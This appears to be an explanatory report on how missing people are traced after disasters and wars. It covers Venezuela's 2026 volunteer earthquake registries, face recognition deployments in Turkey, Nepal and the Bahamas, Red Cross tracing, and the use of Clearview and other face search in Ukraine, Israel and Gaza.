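Language models also need too much computing to judge every pair of reports individually. A registry with 82,610 reports contains about 3.4 billion possible pairs, so a faster method has to produce a shortlist first. The model can then judge the doubtful pairs.

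In Venezuela, the clearest effect of language models was on how quickly someone could build a registry.

### Venezuela's volunteer registries

Two earthquakes struck Venezuela just after six in the evening on 24 June 2026. Jorge Bastidas, a Venezuelan developer, was in Bogotá and could not reach his family. Half an hour later, he saw that most people in a YouTube news channel's chat were asking about relatives. BBC News Mundo's *Joven crea software para buscar desaparecidos tras terremotos en Venezuela* (2026) describes how he built a registry, Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela, with Anthropic's AI model Claude. He had the model act as several engineers working in parallel, and the site was online four and a half hours after the earthquakes.

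The form had fields for the missing person's photograph and name, the date and place of last contact, and the seeker's name and phone number. By midday on 25 June the registry held 38,652 reports, according to La Prensa Latina's *Lanzan plataforma para localizar desaparecidos tras los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026). Users had marked 2,605 people as located, and 36,047 were still out of contact. La Verdad's *Reportan más de 40.000 desaparecidos en plataforma digital tras terremotos* (2026) put the total above 40,000 later that day.

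About 800,000 people used the site on 25 June. It crashed, and Bastidas had to rebuild its infrastructure. The next day pranksters began to report politicians such as Nicolás Maduro as missing, and some people uploaded nude photographs. Bastidas blocked certain patterns of names, added filters and a moderation panel, and let users flag false entries. Blocking names could also exclude reports of missing people who share a name with a politician.

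The site also added face recognition, according to El Imparcial's *Joven venezolano crea un software con inteligencia artificial para buscar a desaparecidos* (2026). The registry, whose form had asked for photographs from the start, can now compare people without relying on how their names are spelled. This helps only if there are photographs of people who have been found, many of which would have to come from hospitals and shelters. It is unclear how many people the face search has located. The number of people without contact barely changed between early August and October, so the tool cannot have closed many cases in those months unless new reports replaced them.

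Other volunteers also built registries. Elías Haig, a Venezuelan student in the United States, put up a page with AI features that compiled reports. On 25 June he took it down and passed the reports to larger sites so that it would not hinder them. Two of the larger sites, Venezuela te busca and Venezuela Reporta, ran alongside the one Bastidas had built. After an earthquake in Colombia in August 2026 killed more than 130 people, volunteers there opened "Colombia te busca", according to 0223's *Cómo encontrar a tu familiar en Colombia* (2026). Building a registry now takes an evening. This helps in the first hours, but it also brings back the scattered lists that PFIF was meant to connect.

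### Why the Venezuelan counts disagree

AFP published later figures for the sites in *Race to recover bodies ahead of Venezuela quake cleanup* (6 July 2026) and *Venezuela unable to tally missing from cataclysmic quakes* (6 August 2026).

| Date of report | Site | Total reported | Still without contact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela | 38,652 | 36,047 | La Prensa Latina |
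| 6 July | Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela | Not given | Over 30,000 | AFP |
| 6 July | Venezuela te busca | About 43,100 | 18,100 | AFP |
| 6 August | Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela | 44,418 | 29,518 | AFP |
| 6 August | Venezuela te busca | 44,274 | 17,790 | AFP |
| 6 August | Venezuela Reporta | Not given | 41,311 | AFP |
| 21 October | Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela | 82,610 | 29,486 | BBC News Mundo |
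| 21 October | Venezuela Reporta | Not given | 41,357 | BBC News Mundo |

The October total of 82,610 counts every report the site had received, of which 29,486 remained after volunteers checked entries and removed duplicates. The August total of 44,418 probably already excluded duplicates, which would explain why the total nearly doubled while the number without contact stayed the same.

In August, Venezuela te busca and Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela listed almost the same number of people, but users had marked about 60% as found on the first site and 34% on the second. The second site had 11,728 more people without contact. If the two lists mostly covered the same people, the second site still listed thousands as missing after their families had heard from them. Regular exchange of updates between the sites, which PFIF allows, should have narrowed that gap.

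The lists also almost stopped shrinking early on. The number of people listed as without contact on Venezuela te busca fell by only about 300 between 6 July and 6 August. On Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela it fell by 32 between August and October. The official death toll rose from 6,125 in early August to about 6,500 in September, so workers were still recovering and counting bodies, but few of those deaths seem to have led anyone to close an entry.

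Official figures for the missing are far lower and inconsistent. On 30 June Jorge Rodríguez, the president of the National Assembly, estimated that 30,000 people had been in the disaster zone in La Guaira and that about 19,000 had escaped or been rescued. About 2,000 people were known to be dead at that point, which left roughly 9,000 unaccounted for. Asked on 11 July why there was no official figure for the missing, he said the government could not work from speculation. In late July the governor of La Guaira, José Alejandro Terán, put the number at 1,338, and on 4 August he raised it to 1,579.

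The governor took his first figure from a register of residents, which is a poor guide to who was there that evening, because it was a public holiday and La Guaira has many holiday homes. The family visiting from the United States would not have been on it. Venezuela's last census was in 2011. The governor's figure also covers only one state, while the volunteer sites take reports from anywhere in the country.

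Rodríguez's own estimate suggests that the governor's figure is too low. If 30,000 people were in the zone, 19,000 got out and all 6,500 dead were there, 4,500 would still be missing, about three times the official count. If some of the dead were elsewhere, even more people would be missing.

The volunteer totals are probably too high as a count of people who are dead or trapped. AFP reported in July that the earthquakes had destroyed nearly 200 buildings. If all 29,486 people were under those buildings, there would be about 147 in each, in addition to the bodies already recovered. Some tower blocks could hold that many, but the ten-storey block where Andrés Molina lived housed only a little over 30 people. This check is rough, because the number of destroyed buildings may have risen since July, but it suggests that many entries are for people who are safe, who are among the dead without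 their families knowing, or who are listed twice under different spellings that the volunteers missed.

The UN's estimates depended partly on such reports. EFE's *La desesperada búsqueda de desaparecidos en la zona cero del doble terremoto* (2026) attributes the UN's early figure of 50,000 missing to unconfirmed numbers sent to its humanitarian office. A diplomatic source later told AFP that the figure was wrong and that "around 10,000 or more" was more likely. In July, Jens Laerke, a spokesman for the UN office, called the high online totals "horrifyingly credible" but said the people on the lists were not all under the rubble.

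As of October the government had published no list of missing people and opened no official channel for reporting them, according to BBC News Mundo. Volunteers therefore had no official list to check their entries against, but they had the phone numbers of the people searching. A five-minute call about each of the 29,486 people reported missing would show which families were still waiting for news. The calls would take about 2,460 hours, or a week's work for some sixty people.

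## What has face recognition achieved after disasters?

A photograph can link two records that have no name, age or town in common, as when a hospital is treating a child too young to speak and her parents have her picture on a phone. Since 2019, companies, volunteers and a government have tried face recognition for this purpose after a hurricane, a flood and earthquakes in two countries. Every count of its successes comes from people who built or used the software.

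### From photograph to shortlist

Face recognition software finds the face in each photograph, adjusts it so that the eyes are in a standard position, and passes it to a neural network, which produces the face template. Engineers train the network on many photographs until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people.

The software then compares faces with arithmetic. Real templates usually have hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had two. A missing girl's picture gives (0.6, 0.8), one hospital photograph gives (0.8, 0.6) and another gives (1, 0). The software can score each pair of pictures by multiplying their first numbers together, multiplying their second numbers together, and adding the results. The first hospital photograph scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The second scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so it comes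 lower on the shortlist. The score measures resemblance, so 0.96 doesn't mean a 96% chance that the two pictures show the same girl.

FaceTagr, the system volunteers used in Nepal in 2026, narrows thousands of records to five or ten candidates for families to review, according to Baral's *An algorithm is trying to put names to Nepal's flood dead*. The candidates may not include the right person if the face no longer looks like the family's picture. Samir Panthi, who ran the Nepalese search, claimed up to 99% accuracy for living people. He said matching was less reliable after death because of swelling, injuries and closed eyes.

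### A hospital trial with 51 families

Parents who have lost their home and phone may have no photograph of their child to upload. Chung, Christoudias and Darrell tested a tool that lets these parents search a collection of children's photographs in *A Novel Image-based Tool to Reunite Children With Their Families After Disasters* (2012). The full version estimated each child's skin colour, eye colour and age from the photograph and compared them with the parent's description. Parents could also pick out children who looked like their own, and the tool then moved similar faces up the list. A simpler version used only the parents' choices of similar-looking children.

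The researchers recruited 51 pairs of parents and children at a children's hospital and added each child's photograph to an existing database. Each parent tried both versions, in random order. Parents looked through an average of 24.1% of the database before finding their child with the full version, and 35.6% with the simpler one. If the photographs were shown in random order, they would have to look through about half on average.

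The difference between the two versions was 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 21.5, so the benefit of the parent's description could be quite small. Parents looked at fewer pictures with the full version but took about as long. Afterwards, 87% thought the tool would be very or extremely helpful in a disaster.

The trial was easier than a real search. Every child was in the database, so no parent had to decide when to stop looking, and no parent was searching just after a disaster. But the trial measured how much searching the software saved, which the later deployments did not.

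### The Bahamas after Hurricane Dorian

After Hurricane Dorian hit the Bahamas in September 2019, the American face recognition company Trueface and the Bahamian start-up Bluestone Technology set up a registry called FindMeBahamas (Weiss, 2019). Friends and relatives uploaded a missing person's photograph and details, with a number to call if the person was found. The plan was for face recognition to identify people as rescue workers found them.

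Each missing person received a six-digit electronic number, intended as a record for people who had lost their identity documents. The form didn't seem to ask people searching for someone to prove they were related. Weiss noted that checking this might have taken too long during a search for survivors.

Weiss said more than 4,300 people were still unaccounted for, but did not say who had counted them or how many people had been found through the registry. The companies announced the project about five weeks after the storm, when they were still hoping for results. FindMeBahamas is evidence that two firms could build a face search quickly, but not that it reunited anyone.

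### DerinGÖRÜ and the children of the Turkish earthquakes

The earthquakes of 6 February 2023 killed more than 53,000 people in Turkey. Some of the rescued children couldn't say who they were, and hospitals treated many of them. The Ministry of Family and Social Services set up a database of these children, with photographs, hair and eye colour, birthmarks and other details. The ministry searched the photographs with DerinGÖRÜ ("deep vision"), a face recognition system from a state research centre, TÜBİTAK BİLGEM, that had previously helped to guard strategic sites. According to TÜBİTAK BİLGEM, the system ran one-to-many searches, comparing hospital photographs of rescued children with pictures from missing reports and social media.

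The best-known result is that software helped identify 144 children. This is the developer's own count, given by Gökhan Özbulak, a department head at the centre, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Facial recognition software helps to identify 144 children*. By then, staff had identified about 1,000 of roughly 1,400 unaccompanied children by all methods, so the software had helped with about one identification in seven.

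The ministry later gave higher figures, first in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘People can enquire about unaccompanied children on website’* and then in the Turkish Ministry of Family and Social Services' *Our Minister Derya Yanık Participated in A News Live Broadcast* (2023). Daily Sabah's *1,874 children reconnected with families after Türkiye's Feb. 6 quakes* (2024) reported the count almost a year after the earthquakes.

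| Date | Unaccompanied children registered | Returned to families | Matches by DerinGÖRÜ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | About 1,400 | Over 350 | 144 | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Later that month | 1,858 | 1,314 | 206 | Hürriyet Daily News |
| 24 February 2023 | 1,894 | 1,431 | 269 | Turkish Ministry of Family and Social Services |
| 12 January 2024 | 1,912 | 1,874 | Not given | Daily Sabah |

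Many of the matches did not lead to a reunion. Derya Yanık, then the family minister, said on 24 February that 101 of the 269 matched children had died. Another 49 were in contact with their families and 19 were awaiting confirmation. She didn't describe the situation of the other 100.

The 101 deaths also make the software's share hard to work out. According to Bayar's *Majority of children left without care in Feb. 6 quakes reunited*, the ministry later reported only 16 deaths among the 1,912 registered children. Most of the 101 were therefore probably never on that register, and the software must also have matched photographs of children who had died. Excluding the 101 deaths, at most 168 matches involved living children, or about 9% of the 1,808 the ministry had identified by 24 February.

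That percentage may understate the software's value, because many registered children could tell staff who they were. Yanık said that 300 to 400 children were unidentified at first. If all 168 matches were among these children, the software helped with about half of the hard cases. But staff might have identified some of the 168 without it, through the Turkish Ministry of Family and Social Services' call centre and public search form or, for the youngest, DNA tests. In its *Şubat 2023 e-Bülten*, the ministry still listed 83 of 1,909 children as unidentified.

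In January 2024 the ministry attributed the 1,874 reunions to face recognition, DNA and identity checks together. The press sometimes credited the software with every reunion. Sarıoğlu wrote in *AI program reunites 1,800 quake-hit children with families* that DerinGÖRÜ had enabled all 1,865 reunions made when the article was written, but the ministry official quoted there, İbrahim Kürşat Ergüt, said only that it had helped his department compare pictures and information quickly.

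The ministry's final figure of 1,874 out of 1,912 is a 98% success rate, but it covers only children whom someone had found and registered. Bayar reported that police had asked for a search of schools in Hatay province for 26 children who went missing after the earthquakes.

### FaceTagr and the flood in Nepal

On 26 August 2026 a flood came down the Bhotekoshi river from Tibet into Nepal and carried bodies far downstream. Open's *Nepal Flood Disaster* reported that districts kept separate records, so a family searching in Rasuwa district might not know that a body had surfaced days later in Chitwan. Bharatpur Hospital, in Chitwan, had mortuary space for 24 bodies and received 233 in the first three days.

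Families could search by eye before any face recognition was available. Police put photographs and descriptions of the unidentified dead online and posted a QR code linking to them on 27 August, according to Onlinekhabar's *Police publish QR code to help identify Rasuwa flood victims*. About two weeks after the flood, the list held 1,297 bodies, according to BOOM's *How Do You Find Someone After A Flood?*. Pariyar's *Families scour Pokhara morgue for loved ones swept away by flood* (2026) describes how Raj Kumar Tamang, whose five-year-old son Prince had gone to school in uniform on the morning of the flood, noticed a child wearing a school tie in the police photographs. Other families recognised tattoos and jewellery, which a face search doesn't compare.

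Panthi, a Nepali entrepreneur based in Houston, ran the face search with two former college friends, Vijay Gnanadesikan and Elango MeenakshiSundaram, who had developed FaceTagr in India. It was a volunteer effort rather than a police one. FaceTagr had earlier helped find more than 100 missing children in India, according to IBTimes India.

For Nepal, the group opened a website where relatives entered a missing person's name, age, sex, last known location and distinguishing features, and uploaded a clear photograph. Relatives also gave their own name, telephone number and relationship to the person. The software compared each photograph with pictures of bodies that police had published and with images from social media and elsewhere online. The group passed possible matches to the authorities to check.

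In September Panthi said that families had registered about 500 missing people. "We have been able to identify about 90 bodies," he told the Nepali newspaper Kantipur, and said the families had already received the remains.

### Ninety bodies out of 102

That claim is hard to reconcile with the police figures in the same article. Nepal Police said 1,367 sets of remains had been recovered so far, 498 of them only parts of bodies. Police had identified 102 bodies and handed them over to families. If the claim and the police count are both right, FaceTagr helped identify nearly nine in ten of the bodies returned to families nationwide.

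Police had identified 20 bodies by 30 August, according to The Kathmandu Post's *20 identified out of 669 flood victims as Nepal prepares mass burials* (2026). If relatives recognised those 20 without FaceTagr, the software contributed to at most 82 of the 102 identifications. Panthi's figure of 90 can be right only if FaceTagr also helped identify some of those 20.

The figure of 90 identifications also looks high because only 500 people were registered. About 870 more or less whole bodies were recovered, equal to about 22% of the 4,027 people the government later counted as dead. If the 500 were typical victims, about 108 of them would have been among those bodies. FaceTagr would have had to identify five out of six of them to reach 90, although many of the bodies were badly damaged. The registered people may not have been typical, but they would have had to be very unusual for 90 to be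 easy to reach.

The most likely explanation is that Panthi and the police were counting different things. In SBS News' *Only 7% of Bodies Identified in Nepal's Great Flood* (2026), his company described the 90 identities only as "potentially confirmed". Some of the 90 may have been likely matches that police hadn't yet checked, or bodies that relatives had also found on the police list.

ABC News' *Nepal returns remains of 10 flood victims to families after DNA matches* (2026) reported that authorities had returned 112 bodies to families after physical identification, only ten more than the police count in September. By 6 December they had also identified 13 people by DNA, and they returned the remains of ten of them that day. The two methods together had identified 125 people, or about 3% of the dead.

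If face recognition had been finding most of the matches, the total should have kept rising as more families registered. It may have stopped rising partly because police could no longer take useful new pictures. They buried 335 bodies near Devghat, in Chitwan, on 29 August, so any later face search had to use the photographs already on file. The term "physical identification" also doesn't show why a family looked at a particular body, so some of the 112 may have begun with a FaceTagr shortlist.

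### Why police relied on DNA

The police spokesman, Abi Narayan Kafle, accepted that photographs could help with fairly intact bodies, but called them useless for bodies that were battered by mud and rocks, in pieces or badly decomposed. More than a third of the recovered remains were partial, and many of those would have had no face to compare.

Relatives can misidentify a body even when they can see more than a face. Two families sometimes claimed the same body, and the families of three police officers claimed one in a police uniform. Kafle said technology could be misled in the same way, and that DNA had to provide the final confirmation. A FaceTagr shortlist doesn't remove this problem, because families still look through the candidates. *Post-mortem to ante-mortem facial image comparison for deceased migrant identification* attributes such mistakes to the changes that death makes to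 a face and to the psychological and social pressure on the person looking.

DNA can settle such disputes, but in Nepal it was slow. The country's two laboratories together normally handled fewer than 1,000 samples a year, and the flood brought more than 2,600. The Kathmandu Post's *Two weeks on, families wait for DNA answers* (2026) described the laboratories as overloaded and short of resources, even with help from foreign experts. Long submersion also made DNA hard to extract from some bodies. More than three months after the flood, the authorities returned the first remains identified by DNA. By then many families had held symbolic funerals.

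This delay is the best argument for face recognition in Nepal, because a laboratory that quickly gets a likely name from the software knows which relatives' DNA to compare with a body first. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's floods left thousands unidentified. DNA can help* (2026) argues that investigators should weigh DNA alongside photographs, belongings and the place where searchers found the body.

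A separate group, Rebuilding Nepal, built a prototype that used AI to reconstruct the damaged faces of the dead and compare the results with pictures from before the flood. Karvika Thapa, whose team built it, said they hadn't deployed it and wanted the state to create a framework for such work. Part of a reconstructed face is a guess, so a match based on one would be weaker evidence than a match based on a photograph.

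### What would have happened without the software?

The organisers in the Bahamas, Turkey and Nepal reported no comparison group, and neither did the Venezuelan registry that added a face search. In Turkey, some parents of the 144 or 269 children whom DerinGÖRÜ matched would have reached the right hospital anyway, perhaps a few days later. An earlier reunion still matters to a small child alone in a ward and to parents who think that child is dead.

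In Nepal, the alternative to face recognition was looking through the police list. At ten seconds a photograph, a relative would need about three and a half hours to look through 1,297 bodies, and would then have to keep checking for new ones. Looking through ten candidates from the software would take less than two minutes. The software could therefore spare families hours of looking at the dead, even if it identified no additional bodies. It could also help relatives abroad, since the dead came from some 30 countries (Mohan, 2026, *A small, nondescript lab in Lalitpur now holds the key to identifying*).

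A shortlist can also make a search worse. If the right body ranks fifteenth and the family sees only ten candidates, they may conclude that it isn't there. A relative who looked through the whole list might still recognize the body by a detail such as a school tie.

Organisers could measure these effects without denying help to anyone, most simply by recording whether the family in each confirmed identification first found the person through the shortlist, the police list or a visit to a mortuary. Nepal could also test the system now on the 125 people it has identified, by searching all the police pictures with each person's family photograph and counting how often the right body appeared in the first ten results. The 112 people recognised by their families would be the easy cases, so the 13 identified by DNA would be a better test of how the system handles damaged faces, though 13 is a small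 sample. Families would have to supply their photographs again, because FaceTagr's organisers promised to delete the data after each official confirmation.

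## How is the search different in a war?

After an earthquake or a flood, almost everyone who holds a useful record wants the missing people found. In a war, one of the armies may be holding the missing person, may have killed them, or may be looking for them too. A mother who tells the wrong official that her son deserted and went to his uncle's farm has told the army where to look. The search can also go on for decades after the fighting stops, because it depends on what former enemies are willing to tell each other.

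### Getting answers from the other side

In an international war, each state is supposed to run a national information bureau, which gathers details of the enemy soldiers, civilians and dead in its hands. The ICRC's Central Tracing Agency passes these details to the other side. A special bureau has done this for Russia and Ukraine since March 2022. At the end of January 2026, families were looking for 205,000 missing soldiers and civilians from that war, according to the ICRC (2026). By July, the ICRC's count had risen to 266,000, an increase of about 10,000 a month.

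Better software does little to find a prisoner whose captor withholds their name and posts no pictures. The ICRC therefore asks to visit prisons, where its staff register detainees and follow their transfers, which makes it easier to notice when someone disappears from the records. Even when two sides cooperate, the search can take decades. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the ICRC began chairing a commission of Iraq, Kuwait and their former allies on prisoners and missing people. The commission still meets, and the ICRC credits it with accounting for more than 300 people in 35 years.

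In Syria, much of the evidence comes from the state's own files. Hannah Grigg of the Syria Justice and Accountability Center, a documentation group, told a Geneva symposium in June 2025 that it held over a million videos and well over a million government documents, according to ICRC's *Balancing risks and opportunities*. That is too much for any team to review by hand, so the group built a database, Bayanat, that automates parts of the analysis. Matching these records is like matching hospital lists, but an error can do more harm because a family could be told that a living son died in prison.

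The search for people missing in Sudan's war still relies heavily on people looking at pictures. A photograph the ICRC published in July 2026 shows three Sudanese refugees in eastern Chad looking through photographs for missing relatives.

### Trace the Face

When people flee a war, a public list of missing people can help their enemies. To reduce this risk, the Red Cross photo gallery Trace the Face, started by the ICRC and several European national societies in 2013, publishes pictures of the people searching instead of the people they are looking for. According to ICRC's *How does trace the face works?*, the site shows only the photograph and the family relationship, such as "looking for my brother", without names. The Red Cross does not publish pictures of minors.

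Anyone who recognises a face writes to the Red Cross, whose staff verify the claim and check with the seeker before putting the two in touch. A missing person who learns that a relative is looking can ignore it, and the seeker then learns nothing. A violent husband could still post his own picture, but doing so would not reveal his wife's address.

*Help me find my family* (Bollag, 2018) describes Setarah, a 17-year-old Afghan who lost her parents and brother in 2015 when they boarded different boats from Turkey to Greece. She reached Denmark and agreed to appear on the site, and her father saw her picture in Germany. Staff confirm such matches with details only a relative would know. Red Cross Red Crescent Magazine's *Mixed Signals* describes how Noor, an Afghan in England, named his brother's school and recalled promising to buy him a bicycle.

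Few searches end this way. In 2018 the Red Cross held about 4,400 public pictures and 900 offline ones, half of them of children under 15, and made one or two matches a week. That is 50 to 100 a year, or about 1% to 2% of the pictures. The missing person has to hear of the site and look through it, which is hard for someone in a prison or a village without internet. The site also mainly serves migrants. Its 35 participating countries include 22 in Europe, but not Ukraine, Russia, Syria or Sudan.

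### How the Red Cross matches faces

Software could compare the pictures without waiting for a relative to browse them. The ICRC began developing a face matching system in about 2017 and decided against a commercial product. Vincent Graf Narbel, who worked on it, told Bollag that such products might have been trained on biased sets of photographs. Most of the people on the site came from Africa, the Middle East and Afghanistan, and software trained mostly on European faces could serve them badly. The system also had to work with old, creased prints. The ICRC wanted to keep the pictures off public clouds because most providers were American and some had been forced to hand over data.

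Microsoft engineers helped with the design. They suggested scoring possible relatives as well as possible matches of the same person, so that a man's photograph might lead to his sister. They also suggested giving staff a shortlist instead of a yes or no. Each night, a script would compare that day's new pictures with all the others.

The network also limits what any one office can reveal. A national society sends a photograph to Geneva with a number that only that society can link to a name. According to Bollag, police who forced an office to search for a migrant could learn at most which other society had registered the person. These limits also matter because of hackers, who broke into the tracing agency's data in 2022.

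The ICRC searched only its own collection because people on Trace the Face have agreed to appear, unlike people in a stranger's holiday picture. It acknowledged on its blog that leaving out Facebook and similar sites meant ignoring sources that could help find people.

Face recognition later became one function of a wider search engine, Missing Persons Digital Matching, presented in an ICRC film (2021). The engine compares records in separate databases without copying them from one organisation to another. In one ICRC example, staff in Egypt were looking for someone they believed was in Libya. The engine found a record in Tunisia, from which staff learned that the person had crossed safely to Italy, though they had not yet located the person.

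The results are small. The ICRC's *Missing Persons Digital Matching (MPDM) Tool* (2024) reports 66 delegations using the engine, more than 175 duplicate cases and nine families back in contact, against a backlog of over 200,000 cases. Many possible matches were awaiting confirmation. Duplicates are useful because two relatives who have lost each other may each have reported the same missing person. The document describes matching by names and dates and does not mention faces. According to a 2024 ICRC progress report, the engine searched only the ICRC's own databases, with national societies and other aid organisations to follow.

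The ICRC's July 2026 account of its tracing work mentions exploring artificial intelligence but gives no number of people found by face matching. Face matching has been in development for nine years, and there is no public evidence that it has reunited many families.

### Refunite's case for reach

The non-profit Refunite took the opposite approach. Refugees create their own profiles on its website, which it advertises by text message to large refugee populations, and anyone can search without going through a case worker. Its founder, Christopher Mikkelsen, argues that concern for privacy should not limit how many people a service reaches. In *Mixed Signals* he says that refugees are the best judges of when they are at risk, and that it is patronising to assume they don't understand the dangers. They already post photographs on Facebook with the location attached, so an aid agency cannot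 control what becomes public just by restricting access to its own records.

Refunite stores its data in Germany under European law, but he says it would be "foolish" to claim the data is safe when hackers have broken into companies with much stronger defences. In late 2017 a technology firm got into a platform that aid agencies use and gained access to the photographs, family details and map coordinates of more than 8,000 families in West Africa.

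Mikkelsen's argument is persuasive for people who sign up, since they can weigh the danger of being seen against the chance of finding a relative, but it is weaker for everyone else. An army could search an open platform as easily as relatives could, and a profile showing that a man has fled abroad may endanger his parents at home. Refugees also can't judge what a future government will do with the list.

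Florence Anselmo of the Central Tracing Agency thinks both services are needed. An open platform may find someone at once, she says, but a family whose relative is dead or detained needs an organisation that can enter prisons and follow the case. The search also needs people on foot, such as the Red Crescent volunteers in Afghanistan who go to the missing person's village and ask the elder, the imam and the baker.

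### Clearview's offer to Ukraine

Clearview AI, an American company, has a far larger collection than either service. It copied billions of photographs from public websites without asking the people in them. Its shortlists link each face to the page it came from, which often gives a name.

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to Ukrainian officials offering free access and training. The company already had more than two billion pictures from Russian social media. IT Pro's *Ukraine given access to Clearview AI's controversial facial recognition tech* lists reuniting displaced families among the uses the company announced, along with identifying Russian soldiers and the dead.

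Military uses grew fastest. In November 2023, Bergengruen's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* reported that more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies had access. They used it to check people at roadblocks, identify citizens who had lost their papers, and build cases against suspected collaborators. Hill's *Facial Recognition Goes to War* (2022) reports that officials also used it on prisoners of war. Bergengruen gives numbers for soldiers and abducted children but none for reunited refugee families.

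Ukrainian officials credited Clearview's software with helping to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, and Clearview counted at least 350,000 searches. If those searches produced all the names, about two in three identified someone new, which is a high rate for battlefield pictures. Neither the officials nor Clearview said how many identifications were wrong.

Ukraine also searched for the names of dead Russian soldiers and messaged their families so that they could claim the bodies, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI facial recognition being used to deliver news*. The interior ministry put the names on a public website, which listed more than 71,000 people by November 2023. A Russian mother whose government had told her nothing could get her first news of her son this way. The site was also propaganda, since the ministry built it to counter Russian denials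 of heavy losses.

Such news officially goes through the information bureaus and the ICRC. A public list is faster, but relatives may read a name that nobody has confirmed. Death also changes faces, as it did in Nepal. Ton-That himself said that nobody should use Clearview as the only means of identification, according to Screenshot's *Ukraine begins using Clearview AI’s facial recognition technology against Russia*. A mistake at a roadblock could be worse. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an American anti-surveillance group, warned that the technology could harm the people it was meant to help.

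Tetiana Avdieieva, a human rights lawyer in Kyiv, fears that the authorities could turn the software on activists after the war. Officials have been reluctant to explain how long they keep the data, and have spoken of extending the software's use to customs and banking. Several European regulators have ruled Clearview's collection illegal. In October 2026, the company was still fighting a British fine and deletion order, and argued that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

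### Ukraine's deported children

The search for children whom Russia took from orphanages and shelters is the best humanitarian argument for using Clearview in Ukraine. Prosecutors responsible for Crimea used it to compare photographs of the missing children with pictures on Russian social media, including family snapshots. By November 2023 they had identified 198 children, confirmed that they were in Russia or occupied territory, and identified their adoptive parents.

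This is an achievement, because the people holding the children had no reason to report them. But 198 is about 1% of the 20,775 cases of deportation or forced transfer that Ukraine's justice ministry has verified, according to h.ua's *Україна повернула 2 881 дитину з депортації та примусового переміщення* (2026). The true number of cases is probably higher, since Ukraine can count only the children it has information about.

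Software can supply a child's name, an address and evidence for a court, but Russia still has to let the child go. By December 2026 Ukraine had recovered 2,881 children, about 14% of the verified number. That is about 50 a month over 57 months, and at that rate recovering the remaining 17,900 would take almost 30 years. In March a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian authorities had "unjustifiably delayed" returns, according to DW.

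Children's faces also become harder to match as they grow. A child who was two in 2022 is now six or seven, and the family's last photograph may be of a toddler. The search therefore needs people who keep track of the children over time. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, one of the main groups doing this, could run out of money around Christmas, according to Stanovych (2026) in *Ukraine has returned 2,881 children Russia deported or forcibly transferred since 2022*.

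### Israel after 7 October 2023

When Hamas and other armed groups attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, they filmed much of what they did. Hadas Kalderon's older daughter found an 18-second clip of gunmen leading away her 12-year-old brother, Erez. Such footage gave searchers pictures of captives posted by their captors, which are rare in a war.

Volunteers in Tel Aviv, led by the former deputy head of the national cyber agency, Refael Franco, downloaded clips and used Amazon's face recognition service to compare the faces with photographs from the government and the families. Global News' *Inside the 'civilian war room' where Israeli volunteers hunt for the prisoners* reported about 50 matches in a collection of 300,000 images, and Biometric Update's *Israel is using Amazon Rekognition to locate missing and dead* later reported about 60. A match could show that someone had been alive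 when the attackers filmed, and landmarks in the picture could show where, but the captors kept moving the hostages, so the picture could not show where the person was a week later.

A larger group, led by the data scientist Karine Nahon, had 1,500 volunteers and 200,000 videos. Ordinary face recognition often failed because victims were covered in blood or their faces were destroyed, so the volunteers also looked for tattoos, jewellery and patterns on pyjamas. According to ISRAEL21c's *How volunteers used AI to identify the missing from October 7*, they cut a list of 10,000 possible missing people to about 4,300 in three days, and resolved all but 50 cases in three and a half weeks.

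That count is Nahon's own, and much of the work was taking people who were safe off the list of the missing, as on Maui. In mid-October, Israel counted at least 1,400 dead and 203 hostages. Even if all of them were among the 4,300, about 2,650 of the settled cases were people who had survived and were free. Nahon's count doesn't separate the software's contribution from that of volunteers who made phone calls and watched videos.

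Existing records seem to have mattered more than the software for identifying the dead after the Hamas attack on Israel. Biometric Update's *Biometrics are helping to identify victims of Hamas attack in Israel* reports that by 12 October Israel had identified all 222 dead soldiers recovered but only 361 of the 854 dead civilians. The army already had its soldiers' biometric data, while the civilian database was incomplete.

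Both groups of volunteers gave their data to the state. Franco's database of about 1,000 people already included hostage takers as well as hostages, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2023). Nahon's team deliberately identified and tracked the kidnappers to find the hostages, because the kidnappers could still be seen after the hostages disappeared from view in Gaza.

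### The same technology in Gaza

The New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024), based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, soldiers and officials, describes an Israeli army programme that began as a search for hostages. After the ground invasion, the army increasingly used it to look for members of Hamas and other armed groups. The programme used Google Photos and software from the Israeli company Corsight, which hospitals and police had used to identify victims of the October 2023 attack. Soldiers set up cameras on the main roads along which Palestinians were fleeing and scanned people's faces without their knowledge or consent.

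On 19 November 2023 the poet Mosab Abu Toha was walking towards Egypt with his family when soldiers told him to step out of the crowd. He had shown no identification, but half an hour later they called him by his full name. He says they beat and interrogated him over two days before releasing him, and told him it had been a mistake. The military said it had questioned him because of intelligence about contacts between civilians and armed groups.

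Officers told the newspaper that the software had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. It identified Abu Toha correctly, but someone in his home town had named him as a Hamas operative, and the officers said his file held no specific intelligence to support this. Biometric Update's *Wars prompt questions for facial recognition providers and obscure the answers* asks whether the software or frightened neighbours caused the false identifications. In his case the accusation was wrong, and the correct face match allowed soldiers to act on it.

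FDD's *Using Facial Recognition Tools To Identify October 7 Perpetrators* (2026), a memo from an American think tank, proposes using face recognition on footage from 7 October to identify the killers of Joshua Mollel, whose body gunmen took to Gaza, and of other victims. The victims' families have good reason to want this, but it is a criminal investigation that uses pictures volunteers first collected to find the missing.

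### Who receives the match

All these searches use the same technology, but the results differ because of whose faces are in the collection and who sees the shortlist.

| Face search | Whose pictures it searches | Did they agree? | Who gets the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | People who asked for help | Yes | Case workers |
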